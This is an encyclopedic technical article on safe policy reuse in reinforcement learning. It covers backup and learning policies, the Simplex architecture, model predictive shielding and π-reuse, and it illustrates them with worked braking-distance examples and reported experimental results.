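# Safe policy reuse: combining a stored backup policy with ongoing learning in reinforcement learning

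## The two policies and the choice between them

Safe policy reuse is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent keeps a stored policy that its designers already trust and falls back on it while training a second, better one. Researchers use these methods where mistakes during training have serious consequences, such as when controlling a robot or medical device, or running a company. The methods differ mainly in how the agent decides, from moment to moment, which of the two policies to follow.

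### Basic terms

At each time step, the agent observes the *state* s of its environment (for a helicopter, its position, speed and tilt), takes an *action* a and receives a number, the *reward* r. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action. The agent does not know these probabilities at first and must learn them by acting. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An *episode* is one complete run of the task.

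The *return* adds up the rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward that comes ten steps later than another counts for about 60% as much. The *value function* V(s) of a policy is the average return of an agent that starts in state s and follows that policy. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the average return of an agent that first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An agent with accurate Q-values can improve its policy by choosing the action with the highest Q-value.

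An on-policy algorithm learns only about the policy that is choosing the actions, while an off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn about one policy from steps taken by another.

### Why random exploration causes failures

To learn Q-values, the agent has to try actions whose results it does not know. A common method, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. In a board game, a bad random move can at most lose the game. But a machine controller that acts ten times a second with ε = 0.1 issues about one random command every second, and sooner or later one will come when the machine cannot recover from a wrong command. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that ε-greedy learning on a helicopter may cause constant crashes.

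A large penalty for crashing does not solve this, because the agent has to crash before it can learn from the penalty. Methods that estimate the probability of failure from experience have the same problem, since they need repeated helicopter crashes or company bankruptcies before the estimate is reliable. Failures also interrupt learning. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, somebody has to wipe up the milk and put a carton back, and the robot collects no experience in the meantime. In marketing or finance, failures lose money, and the losses tend to be largest early on, when the agent knows least. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) lists the lack of control over the policies an agent uses while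 learning among the main obstacles to real-world use.

An agent can sometimes do its crashing in a simulator, but García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a simulator is not always available, and that a policy that was safe in simulation can fail badly on the real machine. The agent then has to keep learning there. Starting with a good policy, such as one copied from a human pilot's demonstrations, helps only until the agent begins to vary it in search of a better one. Nothing then prevents a bad variation from causing a crash. In their survey, García and Fernández conclude that some further mechanism has to guide this exploration.

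### The backup policy, the learning policy and the selection rule

Safe policy reuse keeps a trusted policy stored for the agent to fall back on while it learns. This is the *backup policy*. The *learning policy* is the one that the agent improves from ongoing experience, and the *selection rule* selects which of the two acts at each step. Typically, the learning policy proposes an action, the rule tests the state or the proposed action, and the agent carries out either that action or the backup policy's. A step at which the backup policy acts instead of the learning policy is an *intervention*.

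*SEVI* (2026), a method for training on real robots, carries out the learning policy's proposed action only if its estimated risk is low and the estimate is based on enough data. Otherwise, the backup policy acts until the learning policy's proposals meet both conditions again.

The choice does not have to be all or nothing. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) treats an ordinary switch as a weighted sum of two controllers' commands, in which one weight is 1 and the other 0, and then extends the scheme to changing weights. A *selection weight* w is a number from 0 to 1 that does this job for the backup. In some methods w is the backup's probability of acting at a given step. In others it is the backup's share in a blended action:

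action = w × (backup's action) + (1 − w) × (learning policy's action)

Choosing one of the two policies at random has a different physical effect from blending their actions. Suppose that w = 0.5 and that one policy calls for full throttle while the other calls for equally strong braking. With a random choice, the vehicle either accelerates or brakes. With a blend, the two actions cancel and the vehicle coasts.

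Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. García and Fernández call the backup a "teacher" or "baseline policy", Garcelon and colleagues call it a "baseline policy", and Wendl, As and colleagues call it a "policy prior" in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026). Thananjeyan and colleagues use "recovery policy" for the backup and "task policy" for the one that learns to do the job. *RECREG* (2026) also uses "task policy" but pairs it with "backup policy". Other papers use "safe prior" or "guide". Control engineers call the backup a "safety controller", "baseline controller" or "high-assurance controller", and its partner an "advanced" or "high-performance controller".

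Despite the name, a teacher need not be an expert, and may be a human or a simple controller. The backup also need not be finished when learning starts. *RECREG* trains both policies at the same time, while *SEVI* prepares its backup beforehand from recorded data, because a real robot needs recovery actions when it is close to failure, and that is a bad time to experiment.

### Three meanings of "safe"

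Papers in this field promise safety in at least three senses, and a method can keep one of these promises while breaking another.

The strictest guarantee is that the agent never enters an *error state*. Following Geibel and Wysotzki, García and Fernández define this as a state in which the episode ends with damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or anything outside it. They define the risk of a state under a given policy as the probability that a run which starts there and follows that policy ends in an error state. The risk is 1 in an error state and 0 in a harmless final state. Everywhere else it depends on the policy, so the same state can have a risk of 0 under one policy and 1 under another.

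A looser promise puts a limit on expected cost. The *constrained Markov decision process* adds a second signal to the standard model, a cost c that is zero or positive at every step. The agent then looks for the policy that achieves

the largest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

subject to: expected value of c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … ≤ d

where d is the *safety budget*. Suppose that a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, that everything else costs nothing, and that there is no discounting of costs. The expected cost is then just the probability of a crash, and d = 0.01 permits one crash in a hundred episodes on average. Thananjeyan and colleagues work with costs of this 0-or-1 kind. At d = 0 the constraint turns back into the strict promise about error states. Any larger budget makes sense only for failures that somebody can repair and pay for. As García and Fernández remark about a real helicopter,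 after the first impact there will probably be no helicopter left to learn with.

If the cost were simply subtracted from the reward, enough reward could offset any amount of harm. Wendl and colleagues stress that keeping the two signals separate prevents this. They also explain that safe exploration requires the constraint to hold for the policy the agent uses in every episode, including the first. The agent may earn low reward while it learns, but it must not exceed the cost budget.

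Garcelon and colleagues promise something else, namely that the agent never earns much less than the backup would have earned. After every episode k, they require with high probability that

V(policy 1) + … + V(policy k) ≥ (1 − α) × k × V(backup)

where each V is the expected return of the policy from the starting state, and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction that the agent may give up. The condition is cumulative, so the agent can save up. Take a backup that earns 100 per episode, and α = 0.1. After twenty episodes with the backup, the agent has an expected total of 2,000, while the requirement for twenty-one episodes is only 1,890. The next episode could earn nothing at all and the condition would still hold. Nothing in it mentions crashes, which matter only as far as they lower the reward.

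*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) explains that conservative exploration restricts the learning algorithm, whereas a constrained Markov decision process restricts the policy that the algorithm is looking for. A budget on cost can therefore permanently rule out the policy with the highest reward, while a floor on earnings only restricts how the agent reaches that policy.

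### Protection and discovery

When the backup acts, the step is protected, but the agent learns little about better actions because it does not observe what would have followed from the action the learning policy proposed. An agent that builds a model of its environment can use data from any policy, and Garcelon and colleagues use the backup's steps in this way, but those data cluster around what the backup already does.

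García and Fernández illustrate the problem with a robot that tries to improve on its teacher's route near a cliff by adding random noise to the teacher's actions. With no noise, the robot never falls off the cliff but never finds a better route. With a little noise, it tries slightly different routes and occasionally reaches unfamiliar ground, where it needs the teacher's policy to get back. With a lot of noise, it discovers more but is more likely to get damaged. They assume the teacher's policy is not optimal, since otherwise there would be nothing to learn.

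Unnecessary interventions by the backup policy worsen the trade-off. In *RECREG*, the region in which the learning policy may act can be smaller than the region that is actually safe, in which case the backup policy takes over in some states that are safe.

For example, suppose a cart starts at rest on a straight track, ten metres from a wall. Its state is its distance x from the wall and its speed v. Its action is an acceleration, forwards or backwards, up to a fixed limit. Its reward at each step is the number of metres it has moved towards the wall, and because of discounting, early metres are worth more than late ones. Hitting the wall is the error state. The backup policy is to brake as hard as possible until the cart stands still. This works only if the backup takes over while the cart is farther from the wall than its braking distance, which grows with the square of its speed. *Neural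 Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the same backup for a ground rover among obstacles.

On reward alone, the best policy is to accelerate all the way into the wall, since that covers the ten metres soonest. A cost of 1 for hitting the wall, together with a budget close to zero, rules this policy out. A minimum reward based on what the backup earns does not, because a backup that only brakes earns nothing from a standstill, and hitting the wall earns more. Such a minimum restricts the learner only when the backup does the task tolerably well, which is what Garcelon and colleagues have in mind when they call their baseline suboptimal but satisfactory.

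The learning policy has to discover how late it can brake. Suppose the selection rule switches to the braking policy five metres from the wall, whatever the speed, and does not switch back. If the cart's top speed is modest, it never crashes, but it stops short every time and the agent never tries its own actions in the last five metres.

### Where the idea came from

Engineers paired a trusted controller with an untrusted one well before anyone did so to protect a learning agent. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described the Simplex architecture, which they developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to deal with software upgrades. In one of their anecdotes, a research department finds a better production process, but the line manager talks the company out of installing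 it because the last change to the control code took the whole process down. Taking a majority vote among several copies of the software does not help. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the vote cancels the improvement, and if they upgrade a majority, one bug brings the system down.

Simplex lets the new controller run the machine, with a trusted one as a backup. The two may issue different commands, provided that both satisfy the same requirements. Sha and colleagues divided the machine's states into operational states, mishap states (error states, in which there is damage or injury) and hazardous states, which are neither. They demonstrated Simplex on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller has to keep balanced upright, and invited the audience to plant bugs in the control software while it ran. They reported that the audience could improve the control but not degrade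 it.

Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the scheme to a semiconductor manufacturing process. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which builds on a 2001 paper by Sha, treated it as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Later work added learning. In traditional Simplex, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over, and nothing corrects the faulty controller. They added a way to hand control back, and used reinforcement learning to retrain the faulty controller while the backup was running. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also considers using reinforcement learning for the high-performance controller.

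The other line of work aimed to speed up learning and was not concerned with danger. *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Fernández and Veloso, 2006) used policies from old tasks to help a simulated robot learn new ones faster. The robot moved around an office in which the rooms stayed the same and only the goal changed from task to task. It kept its earlier policies in a *policy library* and followed one of them part of the time while learning a new task, a scheme called π-reuse. Driving into a wall did no harm, because the robot just stayed where it was. *Learning domain structure through probabilistic policy reuse in reinforcement learning* (Fernández and Veloso, 2012) still described the method as transfer learning, which means using experience from one task to speed up learning another. García and Fernández adapted π-reuse to a simulated helicopter and a simulated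 company, where errors mean crashes and bankruptcies. They replaced the old task's policy with a safe teacher and made the probability of following it rise with the estimated risk.

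## What a backup policy must be able to do

A backup policy protects the agent only if it takes over in a *recoverable state*, which is a state from which it can still avoid every error state. The selection rule therefore often has to switch to the backup policy well before anything looks wrong.

### Recoverable states and the braking calculation

Phan and colleagues define the recoverable region as the largest set of states that contains no error state and that the backup policy never leaves once it is in control. The region depends on the backup. If a car is too close to an obstacle to stop but can still swerve around it, the state is recoverable for a backup that steers but not for one that only brakes.

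The cart's backup brakes at a constant deceleration b. From a speed v, it needs

braking distance = v² / (2b)

A cart moving at 4 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² needs 16/4 = 4 m to stop. Suppose the agent chooses a new action every half second and the learning policy proposes to hold the speed. The cart would travel 2 m during the next step, so the agent can allow the action only if the cart is at least 6 m from the wall. At 5 m the cart can still stop in time, but after one more step at 4 m/s it would be 3 m from the wall and still need 4 m. The backup policy therefore has to take over at 5 m.

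The selection rule must therefore test the state that the proposed action leads to, as well as the current one. The distance it requires depends on the action. If the cart is moving at 4 m/s and the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for that half second, the cart covers 2.25 m and reaches 5 m/s, from which it needs another 6.25 m to stop. The rule should allow this only if the cart is at least 8.5 m from the wall. At 1 m/s, holding the speed is safe down to 0.75 m. A rule that always switches to the backup at 5 m can act too late at 4 m/s, because the cart can be 5.1 m from the wall at one check and 3.1 m at the next. At 1 m/s, the same rule switches more than 4 m too early.

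### The Simplex architecture

In the Simplex architecture, a simple, trusted controller backs up a new and unproven one. Engineers traditionally work out the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still stabilise the machine, before the machine runs. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains how this lets them use a complex controller that nobody can verify. A monitor checks whether each of the complex controller's commands would leave the machine in the recoverable region, and rejects any that might not. It doesn't need to determine whether the command is correct, which may be impossible.

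Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex software developed specifically for that aircraft. Its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

Phan and colleagues describe several ways to carry out the check. The monitor can shrink the recoverable region by the furthest that any action could move the machine in one step, and switch to the backup as soon as the state leaves this smaller region. This takes little computation but ignores the action the learning policy proposes. If 2 m/s² is also the cart's greatest acceleration, the backup would take over at 8.5 m even when the learning policy proposed keeping the cart's speed constant. With a deterministic model,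 the monitor can instead simulate the proposed action for one step. If the same action can have several results, the monitor can compute all the states the machine might reach and check that every one is recoverable.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the learning policy. Phan and colleagues return control when a simulation shows that the learning policy could run for a set number of steps without triggering another switch, or, more simply, when the state is far enough from the switching boundary. Both conditions are stricter than just checking that the switching condition no longer holds, because otherwise the two controllers might keep alternating.

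*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to tailor the switching rule to each system. The traditional design also requires them to prove in advance that the backup is safe throughout its region. Mehmood and colleagues (2021) remove that requirement in their Black-Box Simplex Architecture. Their backup produces a sequence of commands instead of one at a time. The monitor checks the sequence while the machine is running and keeps a stored sequence to fall back on.

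### Learning where the danger begins

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to let agents explore on industrial plants, for which it is hard to specify in advance which actions are safe. They call a step fatal if its reward falls below a threshold, and they sort states by how close they are to such a step:

- In a *supercritical* state, no policy can guarantee that a fatal step will never occur.
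- In a *critical* state, some policy can still guarantee this, but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state.
- All other states are *safe*.

If the cart is moving at 4 m/s and its maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², it is in a safe state 9 m from the wall, a critical state at 5 m and a supercritical state at 3 m. A state is supercritical only if no policy can recover from it, so a particular backup policy may be unable to recover from a state that isn't supercritical.

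Hans and colleagues paired the backup with a *safety function*, which estimates the lowest single reward that the agent would receive if it took a given action and then followed the backup. The agent explores only actions for which this estimate is above the threshold. It learns the safety function from its own experience, and it tries all the apparently safe actions in the states it has already reached before moving on to states one step further away.

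An existing controller can serve as the backup if it acts safely. If there is none, the agent has to learn one from recorded data. Ordinary Q-learning is unsuitable for this, since it adds up rewards, and a good total can hide one disastrous step. Hans and colleagues changed the calculation so that the value of an action is the worst single reward still to come:

Q(s, a) = lowest value, over possible next states s′, of min(r, highest Q(s′, a′))

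One test of the method used a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but it can also set off a "humming" in the combustion chamber that damages the turbine. At each step the agent can raise the fuel level by 0.05, lower it by 0.05 or leave it unchanged, on a scale from 0 to 1. The humming is then multiplied by twice the new fuel level, so it grows whenever fuel is above 0.5, and it never falls below a small minimum. At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming level of 2, the reward is still acceptable and gives no warning of danger. But even if the agent cuts the fuel at every step from then on, the humming grows almost tenfold before it stops rising, and the turbine passes the fatal threshold.

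The hand-written backup raised the fuel up to about 0.4 and lowered it above that. The learned backup came from 324 recorded steps by a teacher. Exploration was safe with both, but the agent explored a smaller area with the learned one. Hans and colleagues attribute this to the short recording, which left the learned backup worse at recovering, so the safety function rejected actions that a better backup could have recovered from. The two runs also used different methods to plan routes through the explored states, so the difference may not be due to the backups alone. The smaller area had little effect on the final policies. One algorithm found a policy with the optimal average reward of 1.166 from either set of data, while a simpler one reached 1.164 with the hand-written backup's data and 1.132 with the learned backup's.

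A learned safety function can be wrong, especially about actions the agent has not tried. Hans and colleagues left open how to estimate its error.

### Model predictive shielding

If an accurate model of the machine is available, the agent does not have to learn the boundary. It does not have to compute the whole recoverable region either, which can take exponentially longer as the number of state variables grows. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, checks only the state that the agent is about to enter. (A *shield* is a mechanism that overrides unsafe actions.) At every step, the method works as follows:

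1. The learning policy proposes an action, and the agent simulates the state that this action leads to.
2. From that state, the agent simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated backup reaches a state in which it can stay safe indefinitely, without entering an error state on the way, the agent carries out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, the agent carries out the backup's action for the current state.

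The cart is again 5 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, and the learning policy proposes holding the speed. In simulation, this action takes the cart to 3 m. The backup then brakes, but the cart reaches the wall two steps later at 2 m/s, so the proposal fails and the real cart brakes. Half a second later the real cart is at 3.25 m and 3 m/s, where holding the speed fails again. After another braking step it is at 2 m and 2 m/s. Holding the speed now leads to 1 m, exactly the distance the cart needs to stop, so the proposal just passes and the learning policy is back in control. A real system would add a margin, but the learning policy could still try its own actions close to the wall, which it never could with the fixed five-metre switch.

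Bastani proves by induction that this is safe. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the proposal passes, the simulation has shown that the next state is recoverable too. If the proposal fails, the agent takes one step along a known recovery, and the rest of that recovery is still available from the next state. An agent that starts in a recoverable state therefore always stays in recoverable states, however bad the learning policy is. If the simulation takes too long, the agent can safely treat the proposal as failed.

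The backup has two parts. An *equilibrium policy* keeps the machine safe at or near a resting point, such as a walking robot standing upright. A *recovery policy* tries to bring the machine to such a point from elsewhere. Reinforcement learning can train the recovery policy, because the agent simulates each recovery before relying on it. A poor recovery policy makes the shield intervene too often, but does not make the shield unsafe.

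Bastani tested this on a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top. The cart had to move to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (about 9°) of upright. On runs as long as those used in training, the learned policy was safe without a shield and travelled further than the shielded policy. When Bastani made the runs five times longer, almost all the states the unshielded policy visited were unsafe, while the shielded policy stayed safe throughout. A shield with only the equilibrium policy was also safe, but the cart could hardly move because it could never leave the small region around its resting points.

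The proof assumes deterministic dynamics that the agent knows exactly, and Bastani also assumes that the sensors locate obstacles correctly. The method for certifying the equilibrium policy applies to polynomial equations, so Bastani had to approximate the cart-pole's equations to use it in that test. He acknowledges that the theoretical guarantee does not hold in such cases, although the approximation is very accurate. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the idea to machines that respond partly at random. This version simulates many random outcomes and establishes recovery only with a certain probability, as *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) explains.

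### Recovering without giving up on the task

A backup policy that takes the agent to the nearest resting point can keep it safe but ruin its progress. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues measure this loss of progress as *recovery regret* in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). At each state where the backup acts, they compare the best achievable return with the return from taking the backup's action once and acting optimally afterwards. Recovery regret is the average difference, counting states where the backup does not act as zero.

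Their method still checks the learning policy's proposal but changes what happens when the proposal fails the check. A planner then looks among short action sequences that stay within recoverable states and picks the one with the highest reward, counting the learning policy's Q-value for the final state. The agent carries out the first action of that sequence and starts again. This lets a robot steer around an obstacle where it would otherwise have stopped. If the planner finds nothing, the agent uses the ordinary backup, which still determines which states count as recoverable. As long as the model is right, a bad plan can therefore waste time but cannot cause a crash.

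Banerjee and colleagues compared the two versions on 13 simulated tasks. On the five with fixed surroundings, the trained policies triggered neither shield. On the eight with moving obstacles, the ordinary shield intervened 124.1 times per episode on average and the dynamic one 24.7 times. The difference was largest on a task where the agent had to pass through openings in two rotating walls. The ordinary backup kept pushing the agent back out of the first opening, and in most runs the agent could not get past it by the end of training. With one type of agent, the final return on this task was −0.9 with the ordinary shield and 13.0 with the dynamic one.

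The planner needs a perfect deterministic model, and it is slow. Whenever the shield intervened, planning took 0.4 seconds per step, during which a cart at 4 m/s travels 1.6 m. Banerjee and colleagues note that their code was unoptimised, single-threaded Python, so a faster version is probably possible.

### Enlarging the protected region

If the best states are outside the region from which the backup policy can recover, the agent will never reach them, even with better planning. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2025) addresses this with the Reinforcement Learning Backup Shield, which trains an additional backup policy to enlarge that region.

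The shield starts with several hand-designed backups, each of which can keep the machine inside its own small set of states forever. A state is protected if at least one backup can bring the machine from there into one of these sets within a fixed time without passing through an error state. Adding a backup can therefore add protected states without removing any. The extra backup is a neural network. Its reward is the smallest safety margin along its simulated path, including the margin by which it reaches one of the small sets at the end. The higher this reward, the more states the network can recover from.

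The network may be useless at first, but this does no harm, because the shield simulates the network's path before counting a state as protected. An untrained network therefore protects very few states. Near one of the small sets, control passes gradually to the hand-designed backup, so the network never has to hold the machine there by itself.

The shield also interferes less with the learning policy than an ordinary switch does. When the machine is well inside the protected region, the shield searches for the action closest to the proposed one that will keep the machine in the region. Near the edge, it blends this action with those of the backups, and if no suitable correction is available, it hands control entirely to a backup.

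Rabiee and Safari assume that the machine's equations are known and deterministic, and that the control input enters them linearly. They also assume that somebody has already designed the initial backups and shown that each keeps its own set safe. These sets must not overlap, and the machine must start in a protected state.

The shield was tested on a simulated pendulum with a weak motor. One hand-designed backup held the pendulum near upright and another held it near horizontal. The reward was highest at 0.8 radians (about 46°) from upright, outside the region these two backups could protect. Without a shield, the learning policy broke the safety limits several times during training. With the two hand-designed backups, it never broke them, but it could not reach the best angle. With the third backup, it again committed no violations, and after 100 episodes the protected region had grown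 to include the best angle, so the learning policy earned a higher return. The test is small, since the pendulum has only two state variables. The shield also used the same equations as the simulator, so the experiment could not show the effect of a wrong model.

### Where backups come from, and what happens when the dynamics differ

A wrong model can invalidate the calculation. Suppose ice reduces the cart's braking to 1 m/s². The cart now needs 8 m to stop from 4 m/s, but a selection rule based on the old 2 m/s² will let it get as close as 4 m to the wall at that speed. Even though the backup then brakes correctly, the cart hits the wall at 2.8 m/s. An agent's exposure to such errors depends partly on where its backup came from.

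A hand-written controller needs no training data, and engineers can often prove that it is safe. The proof assumes that their equations describe the machine and its surroundings well enough. Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, tested this assumption with a simulated four-legged robot that walked from flat ground onto uneven terrain with unexpected ice. A robot using Phan and colleagues' architecture collided with an obstacle, and one using a related backup scheme fell over. Mao and colleagues' own backup completed the course, in 55.5 seconds on its own and 45.3 seconds with a learning policy. Whenever it takes over, it updates its equations from the latest sensor readings and computes a new controller for the current conditions. It also takes over before the robot reaches the safety limits, to allow for delays in the sensors, computer and motors. The results give one outcome per method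 and no failure rates, so they show that an outdated model can make a backup fail, but not how often. The new backup also assumes that the remaining error in its equations stays within a known bound. Mao and colleagues add a mechanism that monitors this error and tries to correct for it when it grows too large.

A policy trained in a simulator can practise emergencies that would wreck a real machine, and Wendl and colleagues obtain some of their policy priors in this way. This assumes that the simulator resembles the real machine, above all close to failure. Engineers usually try to allow for differences by training on many variants of the simulator, for example with different friction. As, Qu and colleagues (2025) found in *SPiDR* that this was not enough for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. The policies kept within their safety budget in simulation but greatly exceeded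 it on the real machines. *SPiDR* then simulated each action in several variants and added a penalty wherever the variants disagreed about the result. Policies trained with this penalty avoided situations that the simulator predicted poorly, and kept within the budget on both machines, in five trials on the car and ten on the robot. These policies were trained to do a task, but a backup trained in the same simulators would face the same problem. The penalty works only if the real machine is reasonably close to the simulated ones, since variants that all leave out the same effect will agree on a wrong result.

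Stored data from the real machine avoid the simulator's errors, but they have to include recoveries from near-failure. Careful operators rarely get close to failure, so their records may contain few recoveries. Too little data can also have a milder effect. Hans and colleagues trained a turbine backup on 324 steps, which left a smaller area to explore. If the machine has changed since the recording, for example because its brakes have worn down, the policy may also choose wrong actions with high confidence.

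A recovery policy that the agent learns alongside the task, as in *RECREG*, can adapt to the dynamics it encounters. But the backup has had the least practice early in training, when the agent needs it most. Rabiee and Safari avoid this problem by keeping the hand-designed backups while the new one learns, but their simulations still require the correct equations. For machines whose equations are unknown, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach a margin of error to each prediction. The shield can then look for states that are recoverable with high probability rather than with certainty.

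## Choosing by a schedule or by past returns

The simplest selection rules choose a policy by how many steps have passed or by how much reward each policy has earned so far. Unlike Bastani's shield, they need no model of the machine. The stored policy is usually one the agent learned for another task, and nobody has checked that it is safe.

### π-reuse

At each step of π-reuse, the agent takes the action of the old task's policy with probability ψ, which is a selection weight. Otherwise it follows the new policy, with some random exploration. After every step the agent multiplies ψ by a constant υ, and at the start of the next episode it resets ψ to its initial value:

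ψ at step h = ψ₁ × υ^(h−1)

Fernández and Veloso used ψ₁ = 1 and υ = 0.95, so the old policy always chooses the first action of each episode. ψ falls to 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49 after 14 steps and to about 0.10 after 45.

They also made the agent less random as the episode went on. When the agent does not use the old policy, it takes the new policy's best action with probability 1 − ψ and a random action with probability ψ. (They call the probability of taking the best action ε, whereas most authors use ε for the probability of a random one.) The overall probabilities are therefore:

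- old policy's action: ψ
- new policy's best action: (1 − ψ)²
- random action: ψ(1 − ψ)

These come to 49%, 26% and 25% at ψ = 0.49, and 10%, 81% and 9% at ψ = 0.10. In a 100-step episode, the agent takes about 20 actions from the old policy and about 10 at random.

The only reward is at the goal, so Q-learning learns the value of the last few steps before the value of earlier ones. The old policy therefore acts first and brings the agent near the goal, where the new policy soon chooses good actions. Since the old policy chooses many of the actions, the learning algorithm has to be off-policy.

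Fernández and Veloso tested this in their simulated office, a grid of 24 by 21 squares. The robot started each episode in a random place and had 100 steps to reach the goal. Reaching it earned a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, so a 20-step trip was worth about 0.36. They did ten runs of 2,000 episodes each and reported the *gain*, the average return over all episodes so far.

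When the old policy's goal was in the same room as the new goal, the gain passed 0.15 within 100 episodes and settled around 0.2 after 400. Without an old policy, a purely greedy learner reached about 0.1 after 2,000 episodes, although an ε-greedy learner did better. With old policies for very different tasks, the gain stayed below 0.05, worse than learning from scratch.

An unsuitable old policy may mainly delay learning. Fernández and Veloso (2005), in *Exploration and Policy Reuse*, also tested the new policies without the old policy's help. After 2,000 episodes, those that had learned from an unsuitable old policy performed about as well as those trained from scratch, though results varied a lot between runs. *Combining Trained Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, likewise finds no support for a general claim that transfer helps.

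### Choosing from a library with PRQ-Learning

An agent with several old policies has to find out which is useful. In 2005 Fernández and Veloso had the agent try each one for a fixed number of episodes and then commit to the best. In the office environment, 25 episodes per policy were enough to pick the best of four. But the method required a trial length set in advance, and the agent did not use its experience from the trial to learn the new task.

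PRQ-Learning (Policy Reuse in Q-Learning) compares the policies while the agent learns. At the start of each episode, the agent picks either an old policy or the new one. If it picks an old policy, it runs the episode with π-reuse; otherwise, it follows the new policy greedily, with no random actions. It updates the new policy's Q-values in both cases.

The *reuse gain* Wᵢ of an old policy is the average return over the episodes in which the agent reused it. W₀ is the same average for the new policy. The agent picks policy j with probability

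P(j) = e^(τWⱼ) / (e^(τW₀) + e^(τW₁) + … + e^(τWₙ))

This formula is a *softmax*, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. The number τ starts at 0 and rises by 0.05 per episode. Fernández and Veloso call it the temperature, but they multiply the gains by τ, whereas most softmax formulas divide by the temperature. A higher τ therefore makes the choice greedier instead of more random.

Suppose that the new policy has a gain of 0.30 and two old policies, A and B, have gains of 0.15 and 0.05. If these gains stayed fixed, the probabilities would change as follows:

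| Episodes completed | τ | New policy | Old policy A | Old policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 100 | 5 | 57% | 27% | 16% |
| 500 | 25 | 97.5% | 2.3% | 0.2% |

The agent draws a policy at random with these probabilities, as in the algorithm table of the 2006 paper. An equation in the later paper by Fernández and Veloso selects the policy with the highest probability instead, but the numbers are used as chances of selection in the surrounding text and plots. Taking the maximum would also make τ pointless, because the agent would always choose the policy with the highest gain at any τ above 0.

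In one test the library held one useful policy and three unsuitable ones. The useful policy's reuse gain rose to 0.15 while the others stayed below 0.05. The new policy began to improve around episode 100, and by episode 500 its gain was above 0.3 and the agent was choosing it almost every time. When the library held only unsuitable policies, the agent did about as well as a greedy learner without a library. PRQ-Learning therefore limited the damage from bad old policies, whereas π-reuse alone had not.

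### Building the library and bounding the gain

The agent can build its library as it goes from task to task. After each task it compares the new policy's gain with the best reuse gain from the library, and stores the new policy only if

best reuse gain < δ × new policy's gain

where δ is a threshold between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.25 and a new policy that earns 0.32, the agent stores the policy if the best reuse gain was 0.06, because that is below 0.08. If the best reuse gain was 0.10, the library already contains something similar enough, and the agent does not store the new policy.

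Fernández and Veloso gave the robot 50 tasks in random order, each with its goal in a different place. At δ = 0.25 it stored about 14 policies for the building's 15 rooms, with exactly one for most rooms. At δ = 0 it kept only the first policy, and at δ = 1 it kept nearly all of them. The average gain rose above 0.2 for every δ from 0.25 upwards, compared with about 0.16 with a single stored policy and about 0.12 without reuse. A library of about 14 policies was thus as useful as one of nearly 50, at least in a building where the goals can be grouped by room.

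They also proved a lower bound on the average gain while the agent learns a new task:

average gain > η × δ × best possible gain

Here η measures how accurately the agent has estimated the gains, with 1 meaning no error. At δ = 0.25 and η = 0.95, the agent earns at least about 24% of the best possible gain. The bound requires that, for every task the agent might meet, reusing some policy in the library earns more than δ times the best possible gain. It also requires the agent to end up with an optimal policy, which Fernández and Veloso acknowledge could in theory take infinitely many episodes. The proof appears to count the most useful old policy's gain as if the agent reused that policy in every episode, although PRQ-Learning spends some episodes on other policies.

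### Handing over at a set step

π-reuse mixes the two policies throughout the episode. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, use a single handover instead. A fixed "guide-policy" acts for the first h steps, and the learning policy acts for the rest. At first h is large, so the learning policy only has to finish a task that the guide has almost completed. As it improves, the handover moves earlier, until the learning policy does everything.

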